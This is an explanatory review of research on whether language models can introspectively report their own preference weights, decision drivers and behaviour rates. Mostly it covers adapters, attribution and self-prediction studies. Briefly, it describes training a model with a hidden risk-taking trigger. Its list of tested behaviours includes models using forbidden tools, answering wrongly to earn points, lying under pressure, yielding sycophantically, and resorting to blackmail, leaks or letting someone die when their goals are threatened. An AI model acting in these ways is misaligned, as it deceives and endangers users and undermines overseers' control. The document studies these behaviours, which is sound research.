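Suppose researchers could halve a model's aversion to noise without changing anything else in the network. A model that introspects would change its reported weight from −100 to about −50, while a model with cached self-knowledge would still report −100 because its stored description would not have changed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives an example of a correct report that lacks grounding, in which a model can describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, only because its developers trained it to, without having inspected its own structure.

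Fine-tuning is too imprecise to replace this imaginary operation. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett explain that the usual test for grounding is to change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it. Plunkett's and Betley's groups both changed the state by fine-tuning. But training on choices may change the decision process and separately teach the model a new description of it. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing because the training affects the report without going through the decision process. Betley's group had already raised the possibility that choices and reports were "two different effects of the same training data".

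Retraining Macbeth's preferences could therefore show that a model is repeating its old preference weights, but it couldn't rule out that the model relies on a stored description. If the reports changed too, the new training might just have rewritten that description.

Morris and Plunkett conclude that a good test must change the model's internal state in a way that could plausibly produce a correct report only through that state. They thought only one experiment qualified, in which Lindsey added a vector for a concept such as "all caps" to a Claude model's activations and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with injection, so answering "yes" seemed to require detecting the change.

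Even that experiment is open to dispute. A commenter on their post suggested that the vector might make the model more likely to mention the concept, and that answering "yes" would give it a chance to do so. Lindsey reworded the question so that "no" gave the same chance, and got similar results. Singh and colleagues then found that two open models often reported an injected thought when only the prompt had pushed them toward a concept, so a "yes" may mean only that something is unusual.

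### Two conditions applied to attribute weights

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection and apply them to the original GPT-4o experiment. The first is *privileged access*, meaning the report must depend on internal states and not only on cues in the input. They think the experiment controls for this well because the weights were random. They add that the access is privileged only compared with an observer who sees a single conversation. Someone who watches the model make many choices can estimate the weights, as the experimenters do.

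The second condition is *second-order computation*, which means that the report must come from an internal representation of the model's own processing. They compare this to a reflective computer program, which uses the values in its memory as any program does, but can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They regard this condition as unresolved for attribute weights, because the model might be retrieving a stored fact about itself.

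Grounding is easier to satisfy. Suppose the same internal quantity makes a model less likely to choose noisy apartments and likely to write "−100". The report would then depend on the process it describes, so it would count as introspection in the sense used here. Singh and colleagues would want more, because a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature even though the thermometer represents nothing about itself. They would find the evidence stronger if other processes in the model also used the information, for example to hedge. A model that represented its own noise weight in this way might warn that a choice between two apartments was close, or work out what drop in rent would change its choice.

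### Accurate reports came late, and only in large models

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the attribute-weight experiment on open models, whose internals they could examine. The models were five sizes of Qwen3, with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model learned the choices of the same 100 characters and had no training in self-report.

Each layer of a language model works on the output of the one below and contains several large tables of parameters. The researchers trained an adapter that adds a correction to each table, calculated by multiplying two much thinner tables. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, an adapter of the size they used (rank 8) has 80,000 numbers to train, compared with 25 million in the table. Everything the model learns about the characters' preferences is in the adapter, so researchers can remove the adapter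 one layer at a time.

All five models learned to choose well, reaching a correlation of about 0.9 between target and behavioral weights, which the paper calls decision performance. Their reports were much less accurate. Most of the models began with some faithfulness from common sense but lost it as training replaced their ordinary preferences with random ones, and only the 32B model began to regain it.

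The 4B and 8B models had negative faithfulness, meaning that they tended to give high numbers to attributes with low behavioral weights. Leaving out minus signs can't explain this, because a model that left out every one would still score about zero. Chance may contribute, since an average over only 32 characters has a standard error of about 0.09 if reports and weights are unrelated. The researchers tested all the models on the same characters, so if common sense happened to clash with those characters' weights, every model's score would be lower. The small models may also have silently picked one option and then credited the attributes of the other. Changing the options in the prompt would test this. The researchers don't explain the negative scores.

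They then tried 15 training recipes on the 32B model and kept the one with the best average of decision performance and faithfulness. They used two checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from that run for most of their internal tests.

| Checkpoint | Training choices seen, approximately | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 32,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3000 | 96,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

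The model could choose well long before it could accurately report its preferences. The team selected the training recipe partly because it produced faithful reports, so the result shows that accurate reports can emerge from training on choices alone, but not that they usually do. The amount of training needed also seems to vary between models. GPT-4o reached 0.54 after three passes through only 5,000 choices.

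A faithfulness of 0.83 still doesn't establish that the model reports the strength of its preferences. Faithfulness is the average of separate correlations for each character's five weights, and a report that gave every sign correctly but no information about strength would score just under 0.9. The model probably did learn differences in strength, because its decision performance of 0.92 is slightly higher than it would be if the model had learned every direction but weighted all attributes equally. But the paper doesn't score the sizes of the reported weights separately from their signs.

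The delay is evidence against the idea that the model just makes a silent choice in each reply and then justifies it. Averaged over 24 replies, such justifications could score well above 0.8, but they should have scored that high at checkpoint 1000 too, unless the model learned to justify its choices only after that checkpoint.

The early checkpoints had information about their preferences but couldn't turn it into numbers in one step. In the main experiments, the model had to answer immediately, and faithfulness collapsed early in training. When the model could write out its reasoning first, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training. Written reasoning makes the result harder to interpret, though, because the model could make some imaginary choices in writing and infer its weights from them. Lindsey's definition of introspection excludes reports that a model could infer from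 its own earlier output.

Gemma 4 models gave a similar result for size but not for timing. The researchers sampled 15 training configurations across the small E4B model and a 31B model. Only runs of the 31B model combined a decision performance of at least 0.9 with a faithfulness of at least 0.8. In every other run with strong decisions, faithfulness was 0.3 or lower. In the successful runs, the two scores rose together without a delay. A large model therefore seems to help but isn't enough, and a model doesn't have to go through a long period of choosing well without reporting well.

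### Where the network stores the preferences

To find out what had changed between checkpoints 1000 and 3000, Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the adapter. They removed it from the first of the 32B model's 64 layers, then from the first two, and so on, measuring the model's choices and reports each time. They then repeated the process starting from the last layer. If removing the adapter from a group of layers ruins the choices, the choices depended on the adapter in those layers.

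In the later checkpoint, scores changed five or six layers lower in the stack than in the earlier checkpoint. The faithful Gemma 31B adapter also stored its preferences low in the stack. These results suggest that a model can report a preference only if it appears low enough for the model's existing machinery for putting things into words to use it.

This is plausible because information moves only upward through the layers. If layer 50 computes that noise counts heavily against an apartment, layer 40 can't use the result. The top layers may still be able to switch the answer from A to B, but not to turn a preference into a signed number. Similarly, Tang and colleagues suggest that reports of late-layer neurons were poor in their experiments because too few layers remain above those neurons to carry the information to the report.

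Two checkpoints from the same run differ in many ways besides location, so Atkinson's team also controlled the location directly. They returned to the 14B model, which had not reported its preferences accurately when they trained an adapter on all 40 layers. This time they put adapters on only the first 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 or 35 layers. With 10 or more, the model still learned to choose well, with a decision performance of at least 0.75. With 10, 15 or 20, its reports were also much more faithful than when training could change later layers.

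An adapter on fewer layers is also smaller, which might have explained the result. The researchers therefore also trained adapters on only the later layers, and faithfulness was around zero or negative in every case. The clearest comparison is between the lower 20 layers and the upper 20, because both adapters cover the same number of layers. The model reported its preferences well when the adapter was on the lower half, but not at all when it was on the upper half.

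This is good evidence that a preference's location in the model affects how accurately the model reports it. It is weaker evidence for introspection, since a stored description of the preference might also be easier to recite from an earlier layer. The researchers don't know why preferences move to earlier layers during training, even though nothing in the training rewards the ability to report them.

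### Whether choices and reports use the same parts

If a report draws on the decision process, the parts of the network that matter for choosing should also matter for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues tested this by training pairs of very small adapters. Both adapters in a pair were trained on the choices of the same new character, with identical data and settings, but one was trained on top of checkpoint 1000 and the other on top of checkpoint 3000. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well (decision performance of at least 0.9) but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately (faithfulness above 0.9, compared with below 0.3 for the other).

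The small adapters were trained for only 24 steps, on data that contained no reports. Some could still produce accurate reports about a new character, which suggests that the later checkpoint had learned a general way to turn preferences into reports, and not just 100 separate descriptions. However, reports that pass the 0.9 threshold may not convey strength, because a report that gave only the direction of each preference would pass for about half of all randomly drawn sets of five weights.

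*Attribution* means dividing credit for a model's output among its parts. The researchers turned each small adapter up from zero to full strength in seven steps. At each step, they estimated how much every part of the adapter was moving the model's predictions toward those it made with the adapter fully on. They used the prediction of A or B for choices, and the predictions of the digits and minus signs for reports. They then averaged over 50 prompts of each kind to get two lists of scores, one for choosing and one for reporting.

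They compared the lists using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.36). When they repeated the test with 10 pairs not selected for accuracy, the difference was 0.21.

By these scores, layer 38 was the most important for both choosing and reporting in the faithful adapters. In the unfaithful adapters, it was still the most important for reporting, but layer 49 was the most important for choosing. This fits the idea that the mechanism for reporting stays in one place and can use a preference only if that preference is stored nearby.

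Attribution scores are estimates, so the team checked them by switching parts of the adapter on and off. They ranked each adapter's tables by importance for one task, kept only the highest-ranked, ran the model on the other task and measured how much of the full adapter's effect returned. Faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer tables than unfaithful ones to recover the same share. Even randomly chosen tables recovered more of the effect in faithful adapters than in unfaithful ones, which suggests that the overlap between the two tasks is widespread.

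These results support the claim that accurate models use some of the same parameters to choose and to report. But the overlap is partial, since 0.34 is far from 1. The score is also an unreliable guide to any single model, because scores vary within each group, with a standard deviation of 0.26 in the faithful group and 0.10 in the unfaithful group. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen faithful adapter would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 82% of the time. The researchers say that their method distinguishes groups, not individuals, and that a low score is not strong evidence against a report. They also suggest that a faithful adapter with a low score may be giving correct answers that aren't grounded.

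The comparison also has a confound. Every faithful adapter was on the later checkpoint and every unfaithful one on the earlier, so the difference in overlap might come from something else about longer training. To avoid this, the researchers calculated the overlap for each of the 100 original characters at a single checkpoint, checkpoint 1000, which reported some characters' weights much better than others'. Characters with more overlap did have more faithful reports. The correlation, which the team calls "a sign of life", was only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375, so overlap accounted for about 4% of the variation in faithfulness.

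These findings also depend on simple preferences. The target preferences are linear weights on five attributes, and training changed small adapters instead of the whole network. It is unclear whether choices and reports would overlap in a model whose preferences were harder to express as a list of numbers.

### When one stored preference drives both

The overlap fits a third arrangement, which lies between the two original explanations:

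training → stored preference → decision process → choices, and stored preference → report

In this case, something in the lower layers represents Macbeth's dislike of noise. The layers above use it to compare condos and, when asked, to write a number. Changing the stored preference would change both the choices and the report, so the report would be grounded in something that drives the choices. But it wouldn't describe the comparison. If a fault higher in the network left noise out of half the comparisons, the report would stay the same.

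Researchers could gradually weaken the stored preference and see whether the behavioral and reported weights shrink together. This would test how far behavior and reports depend on the same stored strength. Atkinson's team switched whole tables on or off, so their results don't answer this question.

An experiment on a different task gives more direct evidence because it changes activations during a run. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters to state how its answers to multiple-choice questions would change if a hint about the answer were removed. They then copied activations from one prompt into another, one layer and word position at a time, and measured the effects on the model's answer and explanation. Changes that shifted the answer also shifted the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions.

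For comparison, they trained another copy on the same explanations but without the penalty that kept answers from drifting. Its explanations fitted its original behavior better than its current behavior, and the correlation was only 0.527. Some correlation is expected in any model, because copying activations at an important word disturbs whatever the model writes next. The higher correlation in the copy trained with the penalty suggests a closer connection between answering and explaining. But each request for an explanation contained the original question, so the model could have silently answered it and then described the result, whereas reporting an attribute weight takes more than one silent answer.

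For attitudes to risk, the shared cause may be very simple. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B always to pick the risky option, or always the safe one, without labeling either. An adapter on one layer worked as well as adapters on every layer, with the best results around layer 22. That adapter had in effect become a steering vector, because it added nearly the same direction to the model's activations every time, even when the text had nothing to do with risk, such as a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

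The team also trained a steering vector directly, with no adapter, and this single vector made the model choose as intended and describe itself accordingly. When they compared the safe adapter's vector with the model's vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. They suggest that the model already had a general concept of caution, which many of its processes use, and that training activated it. In that case, the same concept would influence both what the model chooses and how it describes itself, and "I am cautious" would be neither a separately stored fact nor an observation of the model's own choices. Kocielnik's group, by contrast, found that the directions affecting risky play were nearly independent of those affecting answers to risk questionnaires, but they took their vectors from other sources, such as card layouts.

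*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* also covers risky choices, using a smaller Gemma 2 model. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, on a single layer was enough to make the model describe itself as risk-seeking every time. The vectors for risk and for writing insecure code pointed in unrelated directions, and neither had much effect on self-descriptions in the other area. This suggests that training does not activate a general mechanism for self-description.

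Attribute weights are a harder case than a general attitude to risk, because the same model has to avoid noise for one character and seek it for another. Wang, Engels and colleagues tested a similar conditional preference by training a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The trained model made almost perfect choices on new examples, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had a trigger. Checkpoint 1000 had similarly learned to choose well without being able to report what it had learned.

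Neither study of steering vectors measured strength. The second asked models to rate their appetite for risk from 0 to 100 but only counted how many answers showed self-awareness. It is therefore unclear whether the ratings would rise gradually with the strength of the vector or jump to 100 as soon as the model leaned toward risk at all.

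## Existing models asked which attributes drive their choices

Models also have preferences that nobody deliberately gave them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 released models choose between tasks and then start on the one they picked. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as alphabetizing a list, and to avoid questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

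An auditor would want models to describe preferences like these, but such descriptions are hard to check. There are no target weights, so researchers can compare a report only with the model's choices. Many of the preferences could also be guessed from common sense. Plunkett's group asked two models for numerical weights for their ordinary tastes, while other researchers have asked existing models the simpler question of which attribute mattered most.

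### Naming the attribute that decided a choice

Freedman and Toni had models choose between two drugs, two public policies or two software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, and each was better than the other on at least one. For software, the attributes were reliability, capability, maintainability and ease of adoption, and the goal was the best five-year outcome for a small engineering team. They tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with more and with less reasoning before the answer, for eight settings in total.

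The model answers in a single line, such as "B. Capability." Because it writes its choice before naming the attribute, it could simply pick an attribute that justifies the choice. A second method avoids this. In a fresh conversation, the model sees the same two options and, without choosing between them, scores how decisive the difference in each attribute is, from 0 to 1. The researchers then make the score positive if the attribute favors option A and negative if it favors option B. The attribute with the largest absolute score counts as the model's answer.

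To find out what actually drove the choices, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each theme and setting, using 4,800 answers to 400 problems. They then tested it on 100 new problems. The contribution of an attribute to a choice is

C = β × d

where β is the attribute's coefficient and *d* is option A's level minus option B's, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. The weights below are those of Ministral in its low-reasoning setting, rescaled to add up to 1. The two products are invented.

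| Attribute | β | Option A | Option B | d | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.384 | High | Medium | +1 | +0.384 |
| Capability | 0.282 | Low | High | −2 | −0.564 |
| Maintainability | 0.195 | High | Medium | +1 | +0.195 |
| Ease of adoption | 0.139 | Medium | Low | +1 | +0.139 |

The contributions add up to +0.154, so the regression predicts A. Reliability counts as the driver of the choice because it contributes the most toward A. If the model answers "A. Reliability", its report matches the regression.

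| Theme | Choices the regression predicted | Named attribute matched the driver | Top-scored attribute matched the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| All | 80.4% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

The choices were therefore fairly systematic, but both kinds of report often pointed to a different attribute than the regression did. The models weren't naming attributes at random, because when the researchers replaced one drug attribute with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models named the replacement in no more than 0.3% of answers. However, common sense could rule out such features, and the study didn't test whether one model's reports fit another model's choices equally well.

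### Why 61% is hard to interpret

The best realistic score was about 80%, even for a model that reported perfectly. The driver is always a point in favor of the option the regression predicted, but the model picked the other option about 20% of the time. If it then named an advantage of the option it had picked, its answer would be marked wrong. The models matched the driver in about 76% of the cases where they could have.

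The scores have a different problem. In the example above, capability makes the largest contribution but favors the losing option, so a model whose scores were exactly proportional to the real contributions would give capability the top score and fail to match. If all combinations of levels are equally likely, this happens in about 13% of problems with these weights.

On the other hand, a model can sometimes match the driver without self-knowledge. In about 30% of such problems, the predicted option is better on only one attribute, so there is only one sensible attribute to name. A model with Ministral's weights and rate of predictable choices would match the driver about 48% of the time if it picked at random from the attributes on which its chosen option is better. Ministral's reports on software matched 49.7% of the time in this setting, so there is almost no evidence that it could identify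 which advantage counted most.

Other settings gave very different results. With more reasoning, GPT-5-mini named the inferred driver for 85.2% of policy choices, though the regression could predict only 89.0% of them. GPT-5-nano with little reasoning was almost as predictable on software, at 86.5%, but named the driver only 36.8% of the time. Reasoning led both GPT-5 models and Qwen to name the inferred driver more often in all three themes, by 11 percentage points on average. Ministral named it less often with reasoning, but that test required a separately trained version of the model, whose choices were also less predictable.

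### Close contests between attributes

Some mismatches occur because two attributes mattered almost equally. With Ministral's weights, a one-level lead in reliability contributes 0.384 and a two-level lead in maintainability contributes 0.390. Maintainability would be the driver according to the regression, but a model that named reliability would be only slightly wrong.

Freedman and Toni measured this using the margin, the gap between the two largest contributions to the option the model chose. They sorted the choices by margin and compared the quarter with the smallest margins to the quarter with the largest.

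| Report | Disagreement in the closest quarter | Disagreement in the clearest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Named attribute | 42.0% | 11.0% |
| Top-scored attribute | 55.3% | 18.8% |

Close contests therefore explain much, but not all, of the disagreement. Even when one attribute clearly led, the models named a different one about one time in nine. The choice of statistical method can't explain much of this, because two alternative regressions identified the same driver as the original in 93% to 96% of cases, and the cases where they differed were probably concentrated in close contests too.

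The researchers also checked which attribute had more effect when the report and the regression disagreed. In 314 such cases, from three combinations of model and theme, they deleted one attribute from the prompt. Deleting the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The regression was therefore usually the better guide. But the named attribute often mattered as well, and "most important" can be ambiguous. In the software example, option A would also lose without its lead in maintainability, although reliability contributes almost twice as much.

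Editing the prompt changes the information available to both the choice and the report, so these tests can't show that the report draws on the process that produced the choice.

The list of attributes in the prompt also limits what a model can report. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) found that models favored hotels near the top of a list, but list position appeared in fewer than 1% of the reasons they gave. The finding needs confirmation, because every retested commercial model gave identical answers on all repeats, even at a setting that normally produces some variation.

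A model's explanations can still be useful when they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help predict a model's behavior, though how much they help varies between datasets. In a dataset on the recurrence of breast cancer, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made highly misleading explanations more common, but changing the tumor's degree of malignancy, the most influential attribute, did not.

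### Whether the scores convey strength

Unlike a single named attribute, the 0-to-1 scores could convey how strong each preference was, and the models' choices did depend on that strength. A rule that gives all four attributes equal weight, using only the direction of each preference, predicted 69.2% of the choices. The fitted weights, which also capture strength, predicted 80.4%, about 11 percentage points more.

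Freedman and Toni also measured the strengths in another way, by setting one attribute at a time to "medium" for both options and counting how often Ministral changed its choice of software. Reliability accounted for 37% of the changes, capability for 30%, maintainability for 19% and ease of adoption for 13%. These shares are very close to the regression weights.

To test the scores, the researchers added up the signed scores for each problem and checked whether the total favored the option the regression predicted. It did 76.7% of the time. They don't compare this with giving every attribute a score of equal size, which would convey only direction. With Ministral's weights for software, equal-sized scores would agree with the regression on about 75% of random problems, counting ties as right half the time. Ministral's own scores agreed on 72.1%, no better than reporting direction alone.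 GPT-5-mini's scores for drugs agreed on about 87%, but without the weights for that setting, it isn't clear how well equal-sized scores would have done.

The models may not all have understood the question in the same way. An attribute on which the two options were equal couldn't have affected the choice and should have scored 0. In three of the settings, however, the models gave such attributes a positive score about 88% of the time, averaging around 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes that differed. They seem to have partly rated how important an attribute is in general. Repeated scores were also more consistent with one another than repeated namings were, but they matched the driver no more often, so getting the same answer again is weak evidence that it is right.

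### Asking for the ratio between two costs

A more direct test of strength comes from medicine. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models how bad it is to miss a disease compared with diagnosing one that isn't there. If a missed case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and the only options are to diagnose the disease or rule it out, the model should diagnose it whenever its probability is above

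1 / (1 + k)

The threshold is 10% when k = 9 and 33% when k = 2. A model that reports k = 9 but whose choices imply k = 2 reports the direction correctly, since both values make a missed case the worse error. But the reported value predicts the wrong decision for every patient whose probability of disease is between 10% and 33%.

The models in the study could also defer the decision, which has its own cost. The researchers gave them cases of possible heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In separate questions, they asked each model for the probability of disease, its decision and the relative costs. They then estimated the costs that best explained the decisions and compared them with the stated costs. The table shows how many decisions each set of costs explained.

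| Model | Stated costs | Costs fitted to the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |

All four models tended to overstate how much worse they treated a missed case than a false alarm. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the stated judgments of how bad each error is did worse than picking one of the three options at random. Asking how bad the errors would be for a specific patient, instead of for the disease in general, helped in some models and hurt in others.

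The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs over the models' reports, because the researchers chose those costs to match these same decisions. The prompt may also have measured something other than a preference, since a model deferred by answering "no" when asked whether it could make a decision, which sounds like a question about its ability and not about costs. Some models deferred almost every time. When the prompt included a probability of disease, they deferred much less often and the fitted costs changed substantially, so no single stated ratio could have been accurate for both versions of the prompt.

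### What happens when a model can answer "it depends"

Many comparisons of what models say with what they do concern broad values rather than attributes. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models yes-or-no questions about general principles, then gave them specific situations with two possible answers. This format hides the strength of a preference. A model that puts truthfulness above creativity in nearly every situation might only slightly prefer privacy to respect, but both preferences look equally strong if it has to pick one value from each pair.

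In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how closely 24 models' stated rankings of 16 values correlated with the rankings revealed by their decisions. For the stated rankings, the models compared the values in pairs. For the revealed rankings, they decided what to do in 3,000 dilemmas, such as whether to report a lie. Each decision counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. In some versions, the models could also answer that two values or actions were equal, or that it depends. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

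| Stated values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varies widely between models |
| May answer neutrally | Must choose | Higher, for example from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May answer neutrally | May answer neutrally | Near zero or negative for many models |

At least 48% of each model's answers to the abstract questions were neutral. These answers probably helped by removing weak preferences, since the remaining comparisons were more likely to reflect preferences strong enough to affect decisions.

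Neutral answers to the dilemmas left too few decisions to rank the models' values reliably. If a model answers neutrally 95% of the time, only 150 of the 3,000 decisions are left to rank 16 values, and those 150 may be unusual. Some models gave so few definite answers that the researchers couldn't build a complete ranking. The low correlations therefore don't show that the models misdescribed their values.

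The answer format also affected whether more capable models appeared to describe themselves better. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the correlation between capability and agreement was −0.2 when the models always had to choose, and 0.58 when they could answer neutrally about their stated values but still had to choose in the dilemmas.

A neutral answer is a rough report of preference strength, so leaving it out discards information. Researchers could check whether a model's decisions are more evenly split between two values it calls equal than between two it ranks firmly. "It depends" would need separate treatment, because a model may strongly prefer one value in some situations and the other value in others. Mahajan and colleagues recommend accounting for neutral answers explicitly, but they don't do so in their own rankings.

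### A caution about number ratings

Asking for a number can also change what is being measured. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied momentary states rather than preferences. They had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were "right now", and compared each rating with a *probe*, which measures the model's activations along a direction that separates, for example, happy replies from sad ones.

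They took this measurement during the model's previous reply, before the question, and again just as the model began to answer. A difference of one standard deviation in the earlier measurement corresponded to a difference of only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. For the later measurement, the range was 0.09 to 0.33. The ratings were therefore much more closely related to the state after the question than to the earlier state, which the question was meant to measure. Part of the later relationship may be trivial, because the probe could be detecting the number the model was about to write.

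Asking the question typically shifted the measured state by 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so the effect wasn't specific to questions about feelings.

Learned preferences should be less vulnerable to this, since they persist across conversations and researchers can measure them without asking for a report. But the ratings had another fault that reported attribute weights could share. A rating was more closely tied to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. A model asked how much noise matters could give a number that reflects the strength of its preferences about apartments in general. Researchers could test for this by changing only its preference about noise and checking whether its reported weights for rent and floor area stay the same.

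## Existing models asked how often they behave in a given way

The strength of a tendency can also be expressed as a rate. When a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, one model might abandon the answer in 10% of such conversations and another in 60%. The description "I sometimes give in" is true of both models, so a number is needed to tell them apart.

In some ways, rates are a stricter test of self-report than attribute weights. Choices reveal only the ratios between weights, but a rate has an absolute scale, so an observer can check whether a stated 10% is correct. A report that gives only the direction of each attribute weight can also reach a correlation of 0.87, but most rates have no sign, so they allow no equivalent shortcut. A model that answers "20%" for every situation shows no correlation.

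How often a model behaves in a given way in one situation may not show how often it does so in another. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges in which a user pushed back against a model's answer. They ranked eleven models by how often each changed its answer. The ranking when the user asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to the ranking when the user only challenged the model. They also note that a simple count of changed answers includes both cases where the model gave in and cases where it corrected a mistake.

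### Nine kinds of behavior

Blandfort and Pawar avoid that mixture by counting only the correct answers that a model abandons. The model answers 20 questions in each of 57 exam subjects, and the user then insists on a different option. Each subject is a *condition* with its own measured rate. The model separately predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. If it predicts the same rate for every condition, it scores zero.

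They tested eight other kinds of behavior in a similar way:

- treating people differently by age, gender or race
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- answering exam questions correctly
- choosing an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- resorting to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die when its goals are under threat

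The twelve entries were six small and medium-sized models, plus three more capable ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) that were each tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. The researchers chose the wording of their questions using some of the conditions, then scored the predictions once on conditions they had set aside, such as 23 of the 57 exam subjects. They dropped 15 of the 108 combinations of entry and behavior, nine because the model never showed the behavior, so there were no differences to predict, and six because the noise ceiling was too low.

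The table shows the average correlations with a model's measured behavior. The last two columns are controls.

| Information given | The model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | – |
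| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

When the models were given only a description, their reports were nearly useless. In many of them, the model denied the behavior outright. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. Seeing the exact questions helped, but the typical score was still only 27% of the noise ceiling. For the long tasks with tools, the models saw only the opening situation, so some of their errors may reflect how hard it is to predict a long interaction.

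The models gave very similar predictions when asked again, so erratic answers don't explain the low scores. In a further test, the smaller models only had to state how many behaviors on a list they would show, without admitting to any particular one. The correlation was 0.00, so embarrassment, or something that functions like it, doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either.

### Taking the model out of the question

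A correlation of 0.24 could come from general information about AI assistants rather than modest self-knowledge. If nearly all assistants give in more often about law than about arithmetic, a model can predict its own pattern from that shared tendency alone.

When the question asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you", with the same information provided, the models' accuracy rose slightly, to 0.28. The 95% interval for the advantage of asking about "you" ran from −0.10 to +0.03. Accuracy should have fallen if the models were drawing on knowledge of themselves. The result was similar when the researchers also removed every "you" from the text before the question.

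A model could still answer the general question by imagining its own response, even though the question doesn't refer to the model itself. There is some evidence of this. When the researchers asked models to predict a different, named model's exam results, the predictions fit the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21).

Other models' answers can't depend on that route, because the model being predicted plays no part in them. Yet the average of the other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the model's behavior, compared with 0.24 for the model's own predictions. This comparison slightly favors the other models, since averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. A fairer test compares how well a single model's predictions fit its own behavior and how well they fit each other model's behavior. The average correlations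 were 0.27 and 0.25, respectively, excluding models that gave the same prediction everywhere. A model's predictions therefore fit its own behavior barely better than they fit the behavior of other models.

The last control uses no reports at all. The average measured behavior of the other models correlated with a given model's behavior at 0.53. Blandfort and Pawar don't expect self-reports to beat this, since it uses test results that the models never saw. It is useful because it shows how much of a behavior is common to all models. The share that is specific to one model is roughly

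1 − (r / c)²

where *r* is the correlation with the other models' average behavior and *c* is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the specific share is 56%. In the study, it was only about 4% for exam accuracy, because the models found the same subjects hard. A failure of self-knowledge there means little, since there was hardly anything specific to know. For breaking the airline's rules, the share was about 97%, yet predictions from the test material reached only 0.11. That test had just seven conditions, so the figure is rough.

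Self-reports may contain a little information specific to the model giving them. After the researchers removed what the other models' behavior could predict, predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with behavior at 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and abandoned answers. But it could also reflect a general skill at reading the questions, which the other models' average behavior doesn't capture.

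Records of a model's behavior are no more useful to that model than to others. When Claude Sonnet 4 was given the same measured rates as each model, it predicted the remaining rates better than the model itself did (0.28 compared with 0.19). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found something similar after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behavior and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

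### Right order, wrong level

A model's report can rank the rates correctly but be wrong about how high they are. Here are two invented reports from a model that abandons correct answers at different rates in five subjects.

| Subject | Measured rate | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 70% | 35% | 40% |
| Philosophy | 55% | 25% | 45% |
| History | 40% | 20% | 35% |
| Biology | 30% | 10% | 45% |
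| Arithmetic | 15% | 5% | 45% |
| **Correlation** | | 0.99 | −0.31 |
| **Signed bias** | | −23 points | 0 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 23 points | 18 points |

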